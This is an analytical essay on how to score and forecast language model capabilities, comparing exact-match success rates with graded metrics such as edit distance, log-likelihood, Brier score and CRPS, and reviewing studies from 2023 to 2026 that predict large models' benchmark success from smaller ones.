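Whether a wrong result is worthless depends on what the user can do with it. The simplest case is a user who can't check the model's work at all. Suppose that a correct result saves V minutes and that relying on a wrong one costs H minutes. If the success rate is s, using the model pays only if

sV > (1 − s)H, which means s > H/(V + H)

If an unnoticed error costs nine times what a correct result saves, the model has to be right more than 90% of the time.

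Now suppose that the user can check an attempt in c minutes and ask again if it fails. If the attempts are independent and cost nothing, getting a correct result takes 1/s attempts on average, or c/s minutes of checking. Using the model instead of spending V minutes on the work pays if

c/s < V, which means s > c/V

If a task takes a person an hour and the result takes three minutes to check, a model is worth using when its success rate is above 5%, rather than 90%, even if every wrong result is useless. Retrying doesn't help if the model fails on the same problem every time. A user who can repair a wrong result faster than doing the work from scratch also benefits from near misses.

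A sum seems to be Wei's best case. Checking whether 15 + 23 is 37 means doing the addition again, so a near miss saves no work. It can even be worse than a wild miss, because anybody would notice that −2.591 is wrong, while 37 looks plausible and might end up in the accounts. Yet someone adding journey times of 15 and 23 minutes loses almost nothing by planning for 37. So even for addition, the threshold for success depends on how the answer is used rather than on arithmetic.

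A formal proof has a stricter requirement. Mathematicians write these proofs in a language like Lean, whose software checks every step. A proof with a gap doesn't establish the theorem. But the check is automatic and takes little compute, so even a low success rate can be very useful. A model that succeeds in 0.1% of independent attempts has about a 63% chance of finding a proof in 1,000 tries, so the difference between 0.1% and zero matters a lot for this use.

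An incomplete proof may also be valuable, because the software reports where the proof fails and a mathematician may be able to fill the gap. Its value depends on what is missing. If 49 of 50 steps pass the check, the last could be a routine calculation or the one idea that makes the theorem hard. A score based on the share of valid steps would be 98% in both cases.

Programs are usually easier to repair. If one passes nine tests out of ten, the failed test gives the programmer a place to start. The fix might take two minutes, or the failure might show that the whole design is wrong. Refactoring a codebase, the LessWrong example of a task that matters, can partly succeed. If a model reorganises 40 independent modules and breaks four, the programmer can keep the changes to the other 36. But if it renames a function that all 40 use and fails to update four of them, the program may not run until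 someone fixes those four.

A completed task can also fall short of what a programmer wants. Armin Ronacher, a software developer, wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra relentlessly pursued completion, but that he didn't yet know how to work with it for actual software engineering.

Translation fits Wei's argument worst. A sentence usually has many good translations, so exact match with a single reference would reject most of them. A translation's value also rises gradually with its quality over much of the range. A rough translation tells a reader what a letter is about, and a better one saves a professional translator some editing. But a missing "not" can ruin an otherwise perfect translation of a contract, and a reader who doesn't know the original language can't find the mistake. For that reader, a fluent translation may be more dangerous than a clumsy one because its errors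 are less likely to raise suspicion, just as 37 is a more dangerous wrong answer than −2.591.

Researchers can still score open-ended writing as pass or fail. Hu and colleagues suggest counting an answer as a pass if GPT-4 judges it better than GPT-4's own. Researchers can measure this success rate and try to forecast it, but the threshold depends on which model they compare against. Someone trying to understand a letter gets no sudden benefit when the translation becomes slightly better than GPT-4's.

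## Whether graded scores measure the same ability

A graded score can substitute for the success rate only if both depend on the same ability. Critics doubt this for two reasons, which people often confuse. First, graded scores are arbitrary, because a researcher can choose among many of them and report the one that gives a smooth curve. Second, a graded score may measure something else, so a model can improve on it without getting better at the task. A score can have either problem without the other. For example, a score that everybody agreed on years ago might still fail to track the ability.

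### Straightening a curve after the fact

The objection that anyone can straighten a rising curve in hindsight is correct. Let x be the logarithm of model size and f(x) the success rate. If f always rises, it has an inverse f⁻¹, and plotting f⁻¹(success rate) against x gives a straight line. This works for both sudden jumps and gradual progress, so the straight line isn't evidence of either.

Several transformations can also fit the same early results but give different predictions for larger models. Suppose one model succeeds 0.1% of the time and another, ten times larger, succeeds 1% of the time. A forecaster could assume that the log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rise in a straight line with the logarithm of size, or use the mirage paper's formula, in which minus the logarithm of the success rate shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold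 increase in size. Both fit the two results exactly. But for a model a hundred times larger than the larger of these, the straight line gives a success rate of about 51%, while the mirage paper's formula gives about 13%.

Strictly speaking, this objection doesn't apply to edit distance, because the success rate doesn't determine edit distance. Two models that get every sum wrong both have a success rate of zero, even if one misses a single digit each time and the other writes nonsense. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the GPT-3 sums, they measured something new about the same answers, and their prediction about answer length could have failed.

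One part of the objection still holds. Researchers are free to choose among dozens of possible scores, and with only four model sizes, some scores will look smooth by luck. Schaeffer and colleagues limited this freedom by staying close to scores that researchers already used. Partial credit was common before the dispute. The 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench include average log-probability, the probability mass on the correct answer and several scores that compare words. The Brier score dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts, and BIG-Bench had already adopted it. Token edit distance was less established. It adapts the older Levenshtein distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one string into another, but the token version and its name come from the mirage paper.

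### Near misses around 10,000

Wei objected that any way of giving partial credit for a sum would be arbitrary. Edit distance treats 98 and 37 as equally close to 38, and it does much worse on 6,217 + 3,783, which is 10,000. Turning 9999 into 10000 takes five edits, because you replace all four digits and add a fifth, while turning 90000 into 10000 takes only one. Edit distance therefore ranks an answer that is off by 80,000 well ahead of one that is off by 1. Koyejo's digit-by-digit scoring has the same problem, since 90000 has four digits right and 9999 has none.

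Edit distance doesn't reliably count mistakes either, so it would not help a defender to reply that it is meant to count them rather than to measure how far off the number is. If the correct sum is 10000, a pupil who adds every column correctly but forgets to carry the 1 from the units column gets 9990. That single mistake produces an edit distance of 4.

The result also depends on how the software splits numbers into tokens. Hu and colleagues give three ways to write "123" with GPT-4's tokens, using one, two or three of them. The last column below assumes that the software splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, so 10000 becomes "100" and "00".

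| Answer | Error in value | Edit distance, single digits | Edit distance, groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9999 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 10001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9990 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 34500 | 24,500 | 3 | 1 |
| 90000 | 80,000 | 1 | 1 |

Grouping the digits gives 34500 and 10001 the same edit distance from the correct answer. If every number were a single token, all five wrong answers would be one edit from the correct one, and edit distance would provide no more information than exact match.

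Edit distance can also improve for reasons that have little to do with addition. Two four-digit numbers add up to at most 19,998, so every five-digit answer begins with 1. A model that has learned only this gets one of the five digits right in those answers. If it also learns to stop after the number instead of adding an explanation, its edit distance falls further.

These cases are hand-picked, and sums like 10,000 are so rare that they would hardly affect an average over thousands of questions. In the GPT-3 test, average edit distance did fall as accuracy rose. The point about format is more serious because it matters most for small models that get almost nothing right, the ones a forecaster would rely on. A researcher could test for this problem by looking at which digits improved. Progress on digits that depend on a carry is better evidence of learning to add than progress on the leading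 1.

### What log-likelihood leaves out

Log-likelihood involves fewer choices, because it uses the model's own probabilities. If only one string counts as correct and the software samples tokens according to those probabilities, the probability of that string is the success rate on that question, not just a surrogate for it. A model that gives "38" a probability of 0.4 will write it in about 40% of attempts.

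Once you average over questions, models with the same success rate can have different log-likelihoods. If one model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 on each of two questions, and another gives it 0.99 on one and 0.01 on the other, both succeed half the time, but their average log-likelihoods are −0.69 and −2.31. Logarithms give a lot of weight to questions the model has almost no chance of answering correctly. Going from a one-in-a-billion chance to one in a million adds 6.9 to a question's log-likelihood, while going from 1% to 99% adds only 4.6. A rise in the average could therefore come mostly from questions the model still almost never answers correctly.

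Many tasks also have more than one correct answer. Suppose one model writes the reference version of a program 30% of the time and some other working version 10% of the time. A second model writes the reference version 10% of the time and other working versions 80% of the time. The second model succeeds in 90% of attempts and the first in only 40%, but the first has the higher log-likelihood on the reference. Hu and colleagues give this as one of two reasons why one generally can't derive the success rate from the probability of the reference solution. The other is that a model can produce the same text, such as "123", from different sequences of tokens, each with its own probability.

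Log-likelihood also leaves out the probabilities of the wrong answers, which matter when the model has to choose. Suppose a small model gives the right option of a two-option question a probability of 0.02 and the wrong option 0.01, with the rest on other text. A larger model gives the right option 0.10 and the wrong one 0.20. Log-likelihood improves from −3.9 to −2.3, but the larger model chooses the wrong option. The Brier score gets worse, because it includes both options. After the two probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the right option falls from 0.67 to 0.33 and the squared error rises from 0.11 to 0.44.

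Wei and colleagues had found something similar in 2022. In an appendix, they plotted the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong options separately for three multiple-choice tasks. As the LaMDA models grew, the two rose together while accuracy stayed close to chance. Accuracy rose substantially only once they diverged.

It may seem impossible for the right and wrong options to improve together, since their probabilities add up to 1. But it happens when a model's probabilities become less extreme, as they did in the larger LaMDA models. A model that picks one of two options at random and gives it 0.99 scores −2.31 on average on both the right and the wrong options, while a model that always gives both options 0.5 scores −0.69 on each. As with the Brier score, the improvement needs no gain in knowledge, so the falling loss of the small models on these three tasks is poor evidence that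 they were learning to choose. (One of the tasks had only 32 questions, so its curves are noisy.)

Another appendix in the same paper compares scores on tasks with written answers. Wei and colleagues left out word unscrambling because they considered exact match the only sensible score for it. The task tests whether a model can manipulate words, and scores like BLEU and ROUGE give credit for whole words. Counting letter edits wouldn't solve the problem, because if a model is asked to recover "planet" from "lpanet" and copies the input unchanged, its answer is only two edits from correct even though it hasn't unscrambled anything.

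### From log-likelihood to accuracy in twelve benchmarks

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) later took up the problem of wrong options. The mirage paper's three authors wrote it with a larger team. It tested five families of language models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The largest model had 13 billion parameters. Most families included checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training, which gave more levels of compute to compare.

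They broke the scoring of a question into steps:

1. Take the log-likelihood of the right option, out of everything the model could write.
2. Convert it to a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the options, so that the options add up to 1.
4. Compute the accuracy or the Brier score.

After each step, they measured the rank correlation between training compute and the score on each question across the models in a family. A correlation of 1 would mean that every increase in compute improved the score.

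On ARC Challenge, a benchmark of difficult science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when scored by log-likelihood. Converting the log-likelihoods to probabilities changed nothing, because it keeps the models in the same order. Dividing each probability by the total over the answer options cut the share to about 40%. Switching to the Brier score had little further effect, while switching to accuracy lowered the correlations again. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

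Converting a log probability to a probability bends the curve a great deal but leaves the rank correlations unchanged. The correlations fall most when the score also depends on the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right option in a four-option question a probability of 0.4. If the other three have 0.2 each, the model gets the question right, but if one of them has 0.6, it gets the question wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues found that for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. They also point out that averaging over many questions doesn't cancel this variation, because a shift between two wrong options only affects accuracy if one of them is competing with the right answer.

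The further drop under accuracy is partly built into the method. Even if every model below some level of compute gets a question wrong and every model above it gets it right, the score's correlation with compute can't exceed about 0.87 when there are many models, because the score takes only two values. The correlation passes 0.75 only if the switch from wrong to right falls in the middle half of the models. So the low correlations for accuracy don't prove that single answers change erratically. The two-value limit doesn't explain the fall from 90% to 40%, since the scores before and after that step can both take any value between 0 and 1.

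The probabilities of the right and wrong options both tended to rise with compute. This suggests that log-likelihood partly measures a model's ability to identify plausible answers, which is easier than identifying the correct one. It would also explain why log-likelihood, the score that follows compute most closely, is a poor guide to which option the model chooses.

Using the Brier score didn't restore the relation with compute. This limits what the 2023 result on LaMDA can show, because the average score on a task can improve smoothly even when progress on single questions is unpredictable. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question, but leave open whether anyone can do this accurately.

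### The case for the Brier score

The Brier score has a justification that edit distance lacks, which is that it rewards honest probabilities. Suppose that the true chance of rain is q and a forecaster says p. The expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the forecaster does best by setting p = q. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. If the chance of rain is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected error of 0.21, while a forecast of 100% has an expected error of 0.30. An all-or-nothing score based only on whether the forecaster named the more likely outcome would be the same for both forecasts.

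The Brier score is therefore close to measuring what matters to someone who acts on probabilities. A doctor deciding whether to order another test would want to know if a diagnosis is 55% or 95% likely, and benefits when a model becomes less overconfident, even if its top choices stay the same. A user who sees only the chosen answer doesn't benefit from that change, and most multiple-choice benchmarks also consider only the chosen answer. Whether a better Brier score is real progress or an artefact depends on whether anyone uses the probabilities.

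### Two graded scores that disagree

Even two scores that both reward honest forecasts can lead to opposite conclusions about the same forecasts. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, had language models read reports on the state of a simulated strategy game and predict quantities such as a nation's treasury or population some turns later. For each quantity, a model gave a range of possible outcomes as five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th.

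They scored these forecasts in two ways. One was the Brier score for a single yes/no event, namely whether the quantity would end up above the median outcome of the simulated games. The other was the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which applies the same squared error at every possible threshold and adds up the results:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, y is the actual outcome, and 1[z ≥ y] is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The Brier score is graded even though the event is yes/no, since a forecast of 60% scores differently from one of 90%.

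Across 28 models, the Brier score and CRPS gave opposite results on whether more capable models were better at forecasting quantities that often fall during the game. Merrill and colleagues compared each model's score with its place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. More capable models tended to forecast better under the Brier score (rank correlation +0.50) but worse under CRPS (−0.51).

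An invented example shows how a model can do better on a yes/no question but worse on a graded score. Two models forecast a quantity whose actual value turns out to be 100, and the yes/no question is whether it will exceed 150. Model A gives a 50% chance to 100 and a 50% chance to 200. Model B gives a 60% chance to 100 and a 40% chance to 1,000. Lower is better on both scores. B does better on the yes/no question, with a squared error of 0.16 against A's 0.25. But B's continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is 144 against A's 25, because B gives a 40% chance to a value much further from 100.

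When the capable models saw a quantity growing fast, they raised their highest estimates to match, so they missed by a lot when the growth stopped. When forecasting Brazilian inflation for the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but its median forecast was still about seven million times too high. Under a Brier score on one yes/no event, the penalty for such an error can't exceed 1.

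Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in records of measles cases in US states from 1928 to 1962. At 16 weeks ahead, the correlation was −0.40 under CRPS but positive under the Brier score at all nine thresholds they tried, so the reversal doesn't depend on a particular threshold. But it varied with the kind of data and the prompt. It didn't appear in simulated series with steady linear growth before a crash, and on COVID-19 cases, naming the country and start date changed the CRPS correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. The team also chose three of the four real-world subjects because the trend was known to have broken, so the results can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

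Either score can be appropriate, depending on the decision. If a hospital has 150 beds and only needs to know whether cases will exceed that number, it makes sense to score forecasts on that threshold alone, but if it has to decide how many beds to add, how far off the forecast is also matters. The term "graded" doesn't specify which errors a score counts or how heavily it weights them.

### What to ask of a graded score

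A graded score can avoid most of these problems if it meets three conditions. First, its designers should settle the details, such as how to split numbers into tokens and whether to rescale probabilities over the options, before they see the results the score will be used to explain. The Brier score met this condition in 2023 because BIG-Bench had already adopted it. The case is weaker for token edit distance on the GPT-3 sums, but researchers can still specify that score now for future models.

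A graded score should also rate every correct answer above every incorrect one. Edit distance does this when only one string is correct, but it penalises a correct program that differs from the reference. Log-likelihood and the Brier score can both rate a model whose top choice is wrong above one whose top choice is right. For multiple-choice questions, a simple alternative is the margin, the probability of the right option minus that of the strongest wrong one. It is positive when the model chooses correctly and negative when it doesn't. In the two-option example, it falls from 0.01 to −0.10 as the choice becomes wrong. But the margin depends on the wrong options, so it would probably follow compute less closely than log-likelihood does.

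The hardest condition to meet is that the graded score must predict later success. Edit distance and accuracy both improve as models grow, but so do almost any two measures of language models, so this isn't enough to show a link. A better test would compare two models that have the same training compute and get no sums right, but differ in edit distance. If edit distance measures progress towards adding, the model with the lower distance should start getting sums right earlier as both continue to train. If it doesn't, its lower distance probably came from something else, such as having learned to begin answers with 1.

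## Attempts to predict success rates from smaller models, 2023 to 2026

Wei said in 2023 that he would value a graded score if it helped researchers predict a large model's success rate from measurements on small ones. Researchers have since tried to make such predictions in two ways.

One method, which Wei proposed as a test, is to extrapolate a surrogate measure and convert it into a success rate. The surrogate is usually the loss on general text or the log-likelihood of reference answers. The conversion is the least reliable step, both when every small model scores zero and on multiple-choice tests, where the wrong options make it less accurate.

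The other way is to extrapolate the small models' success rates directly. This avoids the conversion, but it requires measuring very low success rates reliably.

### What a forecast needs from small models

Direct forecasts mostly use a version of the mirage paper's formula, often with compute in place of the number of parameters:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the success rate, C is the training compute, and A and α are positive constants that the forecaster fits separately for each benchmark. Every tenfold increase in compute divides −log Q by 10^α.

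For example, if a model succeeds 1% of the time on a task where α is 0.2, the formula gives the success rates of smaller and larger models. From these rates, we can calculate how often a 50-question test, with one attempt per question, would show no successes.

| Compute, relative to the 1% model | Success rate | Chance that 50 questions show no success |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.001% | 99.95% |
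| 1/10 | 0.07% | 97% |
| 1 | 1% | 60% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 6% |
| 100 | 16% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 31% | almost 0 |

The three smallest models would all score zero on this test about 58% of the time. A forecaster could not tell from those scores alone whether the task is one that no model of this kind will ever do.

The forecast also depends on α, so measuring the 1% success rate accurately isn't enough. With 1,000 times the compute, the predicted success rate is 20% if α is 0.15 and 44% if it is 0.25. Estimating α takes at least one more measurement, and the other small models succeed even less often. More attempts per question would help. With 1,000 attempts at each of the 50 questions, the model with a tenth of the compute would succeed about 34 times in total.

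### GPT-4's results on coding problems

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published two months before Wei's post, reports that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI registered the predictions before GPT-4 finished training.

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's mean log pass rate, which is the logarithm of the success rate on each problem, averaged over problems. It found that the negative of this average falls roughly as a power of compute. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* graphs the result for the third-easiest group, which had 23 problems according to the graph's title. The forecast for that group was very accurate, and the others were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where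 GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI gives no error figures for any of the forecasts.

This is good evidence that success rates can be predictable over a long range, but the forecast left out the cases that worried Wei most. OpenAI dropped the 15 hardest problems. It also limited the analysis to problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in a large number of samples, because very low success rates are difficult or impossible to estimate. So the small models already had some success on every problem in the forecast. OpenAI hypothesizes that the same law holds for the remaining problems.

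A mean log pass rate also differs from a success rate because averaging logarithms gives extra weight to the hardest problems, as it does with log-likelihood. Grouping problems of similar difficulty limits this within each group. To forecast the score on the whole benchmark, OpenAI would have needed good forecasts for all the groups and for the 15 problems it dropped.

The same report describes a task on which simple extrapolation would have failed. Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect fell as earlier models got larger, which suggested that GPT-4 would do poorly, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

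OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's size, training data or training compute, so nobody outside the company could repeat the forecast.

### Sampling until an answer passes

Hu and colleagues made the first open attempt at the same kind of prediction. Their method, PassUntil, has a model attempt a question until r attempts have passed, and estimates the success rate as

PU = r/K

where K is the number of attempts it took. They set r as low as 1 or 2 and cap K at a large number such as 100,000. Easy questions take only a few attempts, so most of the sampling goes to the hard ones.

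The estimate is too high on average when r is this small. With r = 1, a model with a true success rate of 1% will sometimes pass on its first attempt, and PU is then 1. Early passes like this raise the average estimate to about 4.7%, or to about 1.9% with r = 2. Forecasts and results measured this way have a similar bias, so they can still agree, but both may overstate how often the model succeeds.

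With so many attempts, a model can also pass by luck. In one test, the model must name the film represented by a row of emoji. Hu and colleagues removed films whose titles are common words, such as "it", because a model could produce the right string without recognising the film.

They then derived a law for the success rate from the scaling law for loss:

PU = exp(−cN^(−α))

N is the number of parameters, and c is the sum of constants, one for each token of the answer. The derivation assumes that one correct answer is far more probable than the others, that the loss on all its tokens falls at the same rate, and that a large enough model would get it right every time. If the law holds, plotting log(−log PU) against log N gives a straight line.

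To test this, they trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on code mixed with general text. They fitted the law to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and forecast the success rate of the largest, once from the average success rate on each test and once question by question.

| Test | Measured | Forecast from averages | Forecast by question |
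|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's headline result is a prediction for code generation that deviated by 0.05%, the relative error in the last column of the first row. This is the best of the four results, and the worst is an error of about 19% on Emoji Movie, where the simpler forecast from averages did better. If each of the 164 coding problems had two passes, chance alone would move the measured success rate by around 5% of its value, so agreement to within 0.05% is partly luck.

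The forecast by question also uses loss, for questions with too few passes to fit a curve. Hu and colleagues predicted the loss on the reference answer to each of these questions and converted it into a success rate, using the relationship they had seen on easier questions. They consider the loss a convenience that reduces sampling, and point out that the forecasts from averages, which don't use it, are also fairly close. Those forecasts were off by about 9% in three cases and 21% in the other.

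The largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest, and training it took about 2.6 times the compute because Hu and colleagues increased the training data in proportion to size. Even so, their experiment is closer to Wei's test than the GPT-4 forecast is in one respect. Hu and colleagues detected success rates of around one in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero, and found that these rates rose steadily with model size.

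The method can be impractical when success is rare. At a success rate of one in 100,000, a model needs 100,000 attempts on average to pass a single question once. The method also doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses can hide small improvements.

### Tasks that improved faster than the law

Hu and colleagues also applied PassUntil to eight BIG-Bench tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from four examples in the prompt. On five of them, success rose faster with model size than the law predicts, so the curve bent towards higher success on a plot where the law would give a straight line. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never passed in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge the curve's shape. Each task had only 20 questions.

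This kind of growth is the most worrying for forecasters because a curve fitted to small models will underestimate the success rates of larger ones. Hu and colleagues show that long chains of steps, which Barak used to explain why success comes late, don't produce this kind of growth. If each step follows the law, the negative logarithm of the whole chain's success rate is a sum of one term per step. The terms for quickly improving steps soon become negligible, and the slowest-improving steps then limit progress, so growth slows relative to the law.

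They suggest instead that a model may contain several mechanisms for solving a task, and that success depends on the best of them. In an invented example, mechanism A has a −log PU of 10 in the smallest model and an α of 0.1, while mechanism B starts worse, at 20, but has an α of 0.4. Mechanism A does better until the models are ten times larger. A forecaster who has tested only models up to that size would predict a success rate of about 0.7% for a model 1,000 times larger than the smallest, but mechanism B would give that model a success rate of 28%.

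A formula based on two proposed mechanisms fitted the five curves better than the ordinary law. It has four constants instead of two, so it should fit better whether or not the mechanisms exist. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they fitted these curves only after the fact and are a long way from predicting results on such tasks.

### How well loss predicts success

Using loss as a surrogate for success requires a stable relationship between the two. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same mixture of data have similar abilities at the same loss, even if they differ in size, amount of training data or architecture. But the curve linking loss to ability varies a lot between tasks, and on some tasks a lower loss can accompany a worse score.

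In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models with the same training loss can have different benchmark scores. On the exam benchmark C-Eval, their smaller models could outscore larger ones at the same loss. They attribute this to the extra training steps a small model needs to reach that loss. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the score at a given loss also depended on how the learning rate (the size of the training updates) changed during training.

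In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study that had related task scores to loss through a simple exponential formula. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, varied too much to show a clear curve, showed no trend or suddenly jumped.

The 39% is the share of tasks on which a simple curve fitted the data. Lourie and colleagues didn't hold out the largest models to measure forecast error. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, cite the result as showing that most such fits fail to extrapolate reliably, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. For example, Lourie and colleagues count an S-shaped jump as irregular, although someone with the right formula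 and enough data might predict it.

Lourie and colleagues also show that the same task can look predictable in one study and unpredictable in another. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell as loss improved in one set of models but followed a clean curve in another. The two studies differed in several ways, including the number of answer options. On BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions, one set of models showed no trend because their losses were too similar, but a trend appeared in a set with a wider range of losses. Some of the 28 failures may therefore result from how the experiments were designed.

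### Extrapolating accuracy from compute

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple measured forecast errors in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (December 2025). They ran 130 experiments, training models of up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. They used the formula −log Q = A/C^α on twelve benchmarks, including science questions, school maths and coding. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1.

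They fitted the formula to the models trained with less compute and used it to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. The mean error over the twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. It was 1.7 points on HumanEval and 5.6 on GSM8K, the largest error. A more flexible formula, which allows the trend to change at some level of compute, had a mean error of 2.5 points, though it was more accurate on half the benchmarks.

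Krajewski and colleagues also tested a surrogate measure, the log-likelihood of the correct answers, on the same models. They predicted the log-likelihood first and then converted it to accuracy. The mean error was 4.4 points when they converted it with a straight line and 4.7 with an S-shaped curve, compared with 1.5 for the formula that predicts accuracy directly. Log-likelihood tracked accuracy closely in the models they had trained. They attribute the larger errors to the two-step procedure, because a small error in the predicted log-likelihood becomes a larger error in the predicted accuracy.

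These results support forecasting the success rate directly, at least once it is well above chance. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to runs with accuracy at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were noisy and disturbed the fit. The cutoff is about 30% on a four-option test and about 5% on a coding test. They add that extrapolation is reliable only above an amount of compute that depends on the task. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether anyone can forecast success from models that are all still at chance, which is the case Wei thought hardest.

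It also covers a short range. With an α of 0.2, increasing compute 6.7 times would raise a model's success rate from 5% to about 13%. A thousandfold increase would raise it to 47%, and an error in α would matter much more over that range.

### The two routes on school maths

Krajewski and colleagues found the direct route clearly better, but Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, found little difference. Schaeffer and his two co-authors on the mirage paper wrote this one with Noam Levi. They point out that none of the 46 tasks in the 2024 study required the model to write out an answer. They tested problems that do, 128 from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems.

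One study used Pythia, a public family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, to try to predict the GSM8K success rate of the highest-compute model from lower-compute ones. Forecasts based on compute were reliable only if the lower-compute models included one with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. The relative error then levelled off at about 10%, but this is an error in the negative logarithm of the success rate. If the true success rate is 2%, an error of that size could give a forecast anywhere from 1.4% to 3.0%.

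They also tried predicting success rates from the probability that each model assigns to a worked reference solution. The constants in this formula barely changed even when it was fitted only to models trained with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. But its predictions were only about as accurate as those from compute, slightly better for a few attempts per problem and slightly worse for many. Applying the formula to a model that has not yet been trained would also require a forecast of the probability it will assign to the reference solutions.

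This study's formula for compute includes a constant, the part of −log Q that no amount of compute removes. For a single attempt per problem, the fitted value is about 2, which would limit the success rate to about 14% for a model of any size. This limit may hold for models trained on Pythia's data, but it can't hold for all language models, because GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K in 2023, though OpenAI had included some of the benchmark's training problems in its training data. Krajewski and colleagues leave the constant out, so the success rate in their formula always approaches 100% as compute increases. Including the constant greatly changes predictions far from the data, though it has little effect close to it.

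With more attempts per problem, the constant falls to about zero and success rises faster with compute. But success was also harder to predict at 10,000 attempts, the largest number tested. The smaller models used for the prediction then had to include one with about a thirtieth of the target model's compute. Anyone interested in whether a model can find at least one working solution in many tries needs a forecast of this many-attempt success rate, because a forecast for single attempts doesn't provide it.

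### Questions that small models can't answer

Xu and colleagues, who work at ByteDance, deal with hard questions by separating them from the rest. They call PassUntil's cost prohibitive and use 100 attempts per question for each small model. Their method works as follows:

1. Group the questions by how the success rate changes from one small model to the next.
2. Set aside the groups that show almost no growth or whose curves are too unreliable to extend.
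3. Forecast the success rate of the large model on each remaining group and combine the results.
4. Convert this into a score for the whole test, using a smooth curve that runs from 0 to 0 and from 1 to 1.

Grouping questions of similar difficulty solves the averaging problem in the GPT-4 forecast, because the logarithm of a group's average success rate is then close to the average of the logarithms. Xu and colleagues report a mean prediction error of 1.55% across eight benchmarks for a model with 70 billion parameters.

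That is an impressive result for a model of this size. But the last step extends the prediction to the hard questions by assuming that questions in one benchmark are usually of the same types, so progress on the predictable ones indicates progress on the rest. This is reasonable for a school maths test with easy and hard problems. It would be harder to defend for a test on which the small models fail every question, because none of the questions would be predictable.

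### Ranking models and corpora

A developer choosing between two sets of training data needs to know only which will produce the better model, not how well either model will do. DataDecide, a 2025 collection of models for studying such choices, includes small models and a billion-parameter model for each of 25 data sets. A prediction method's score is the share of all pairs of data sets for which it correctly predicts, from the small models, which data set gives the better large model.

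Patel and colleagues did this with models of 4 to 90 million parameters. They gave each model a worked solution written by a stronger model and measured how well it predicted each token, for example by counting how often the correct token was among its top five choices. A model that can't solve a problem may still predict some of the tokens in a solution, so this measure can detect differences between models whose benchmark accuracy is at chance.

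The best measure ranked more than 85% of pairs of data sets correctly, using about a hundred-thousandth of the large model's compute. Ranking the data sets by the small models' benchmark accuracy took roughly 10,000 times as much compute to get as many pairs right. The 25 data sets form 300 pairs, so 85% correct leaves about 45 in the wrong order.

In another test, they ranked 18 existing models on six difficult benchmarks, including olympiad programming and graduate-level science. A combination of their measures had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the models' actual accuracy, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text. No single measure did nearly as well, and the best one chosen without looking at the test benchmarks reached 0.54. To choose the combination, they also needed to know the accuracy of some of the models on other benchmarks.

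These results are useful for the decisions they concern, but a correct ranking doesn't show how often the models succeed. A measure that puts three models in the right order has a rank correlation of 1 whether they succeed 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4% of the time or 10%, 50% and 90% of the time. Someone who wants to know whether the next model will be able to do a task at all needs an estimate of the success rate itself.

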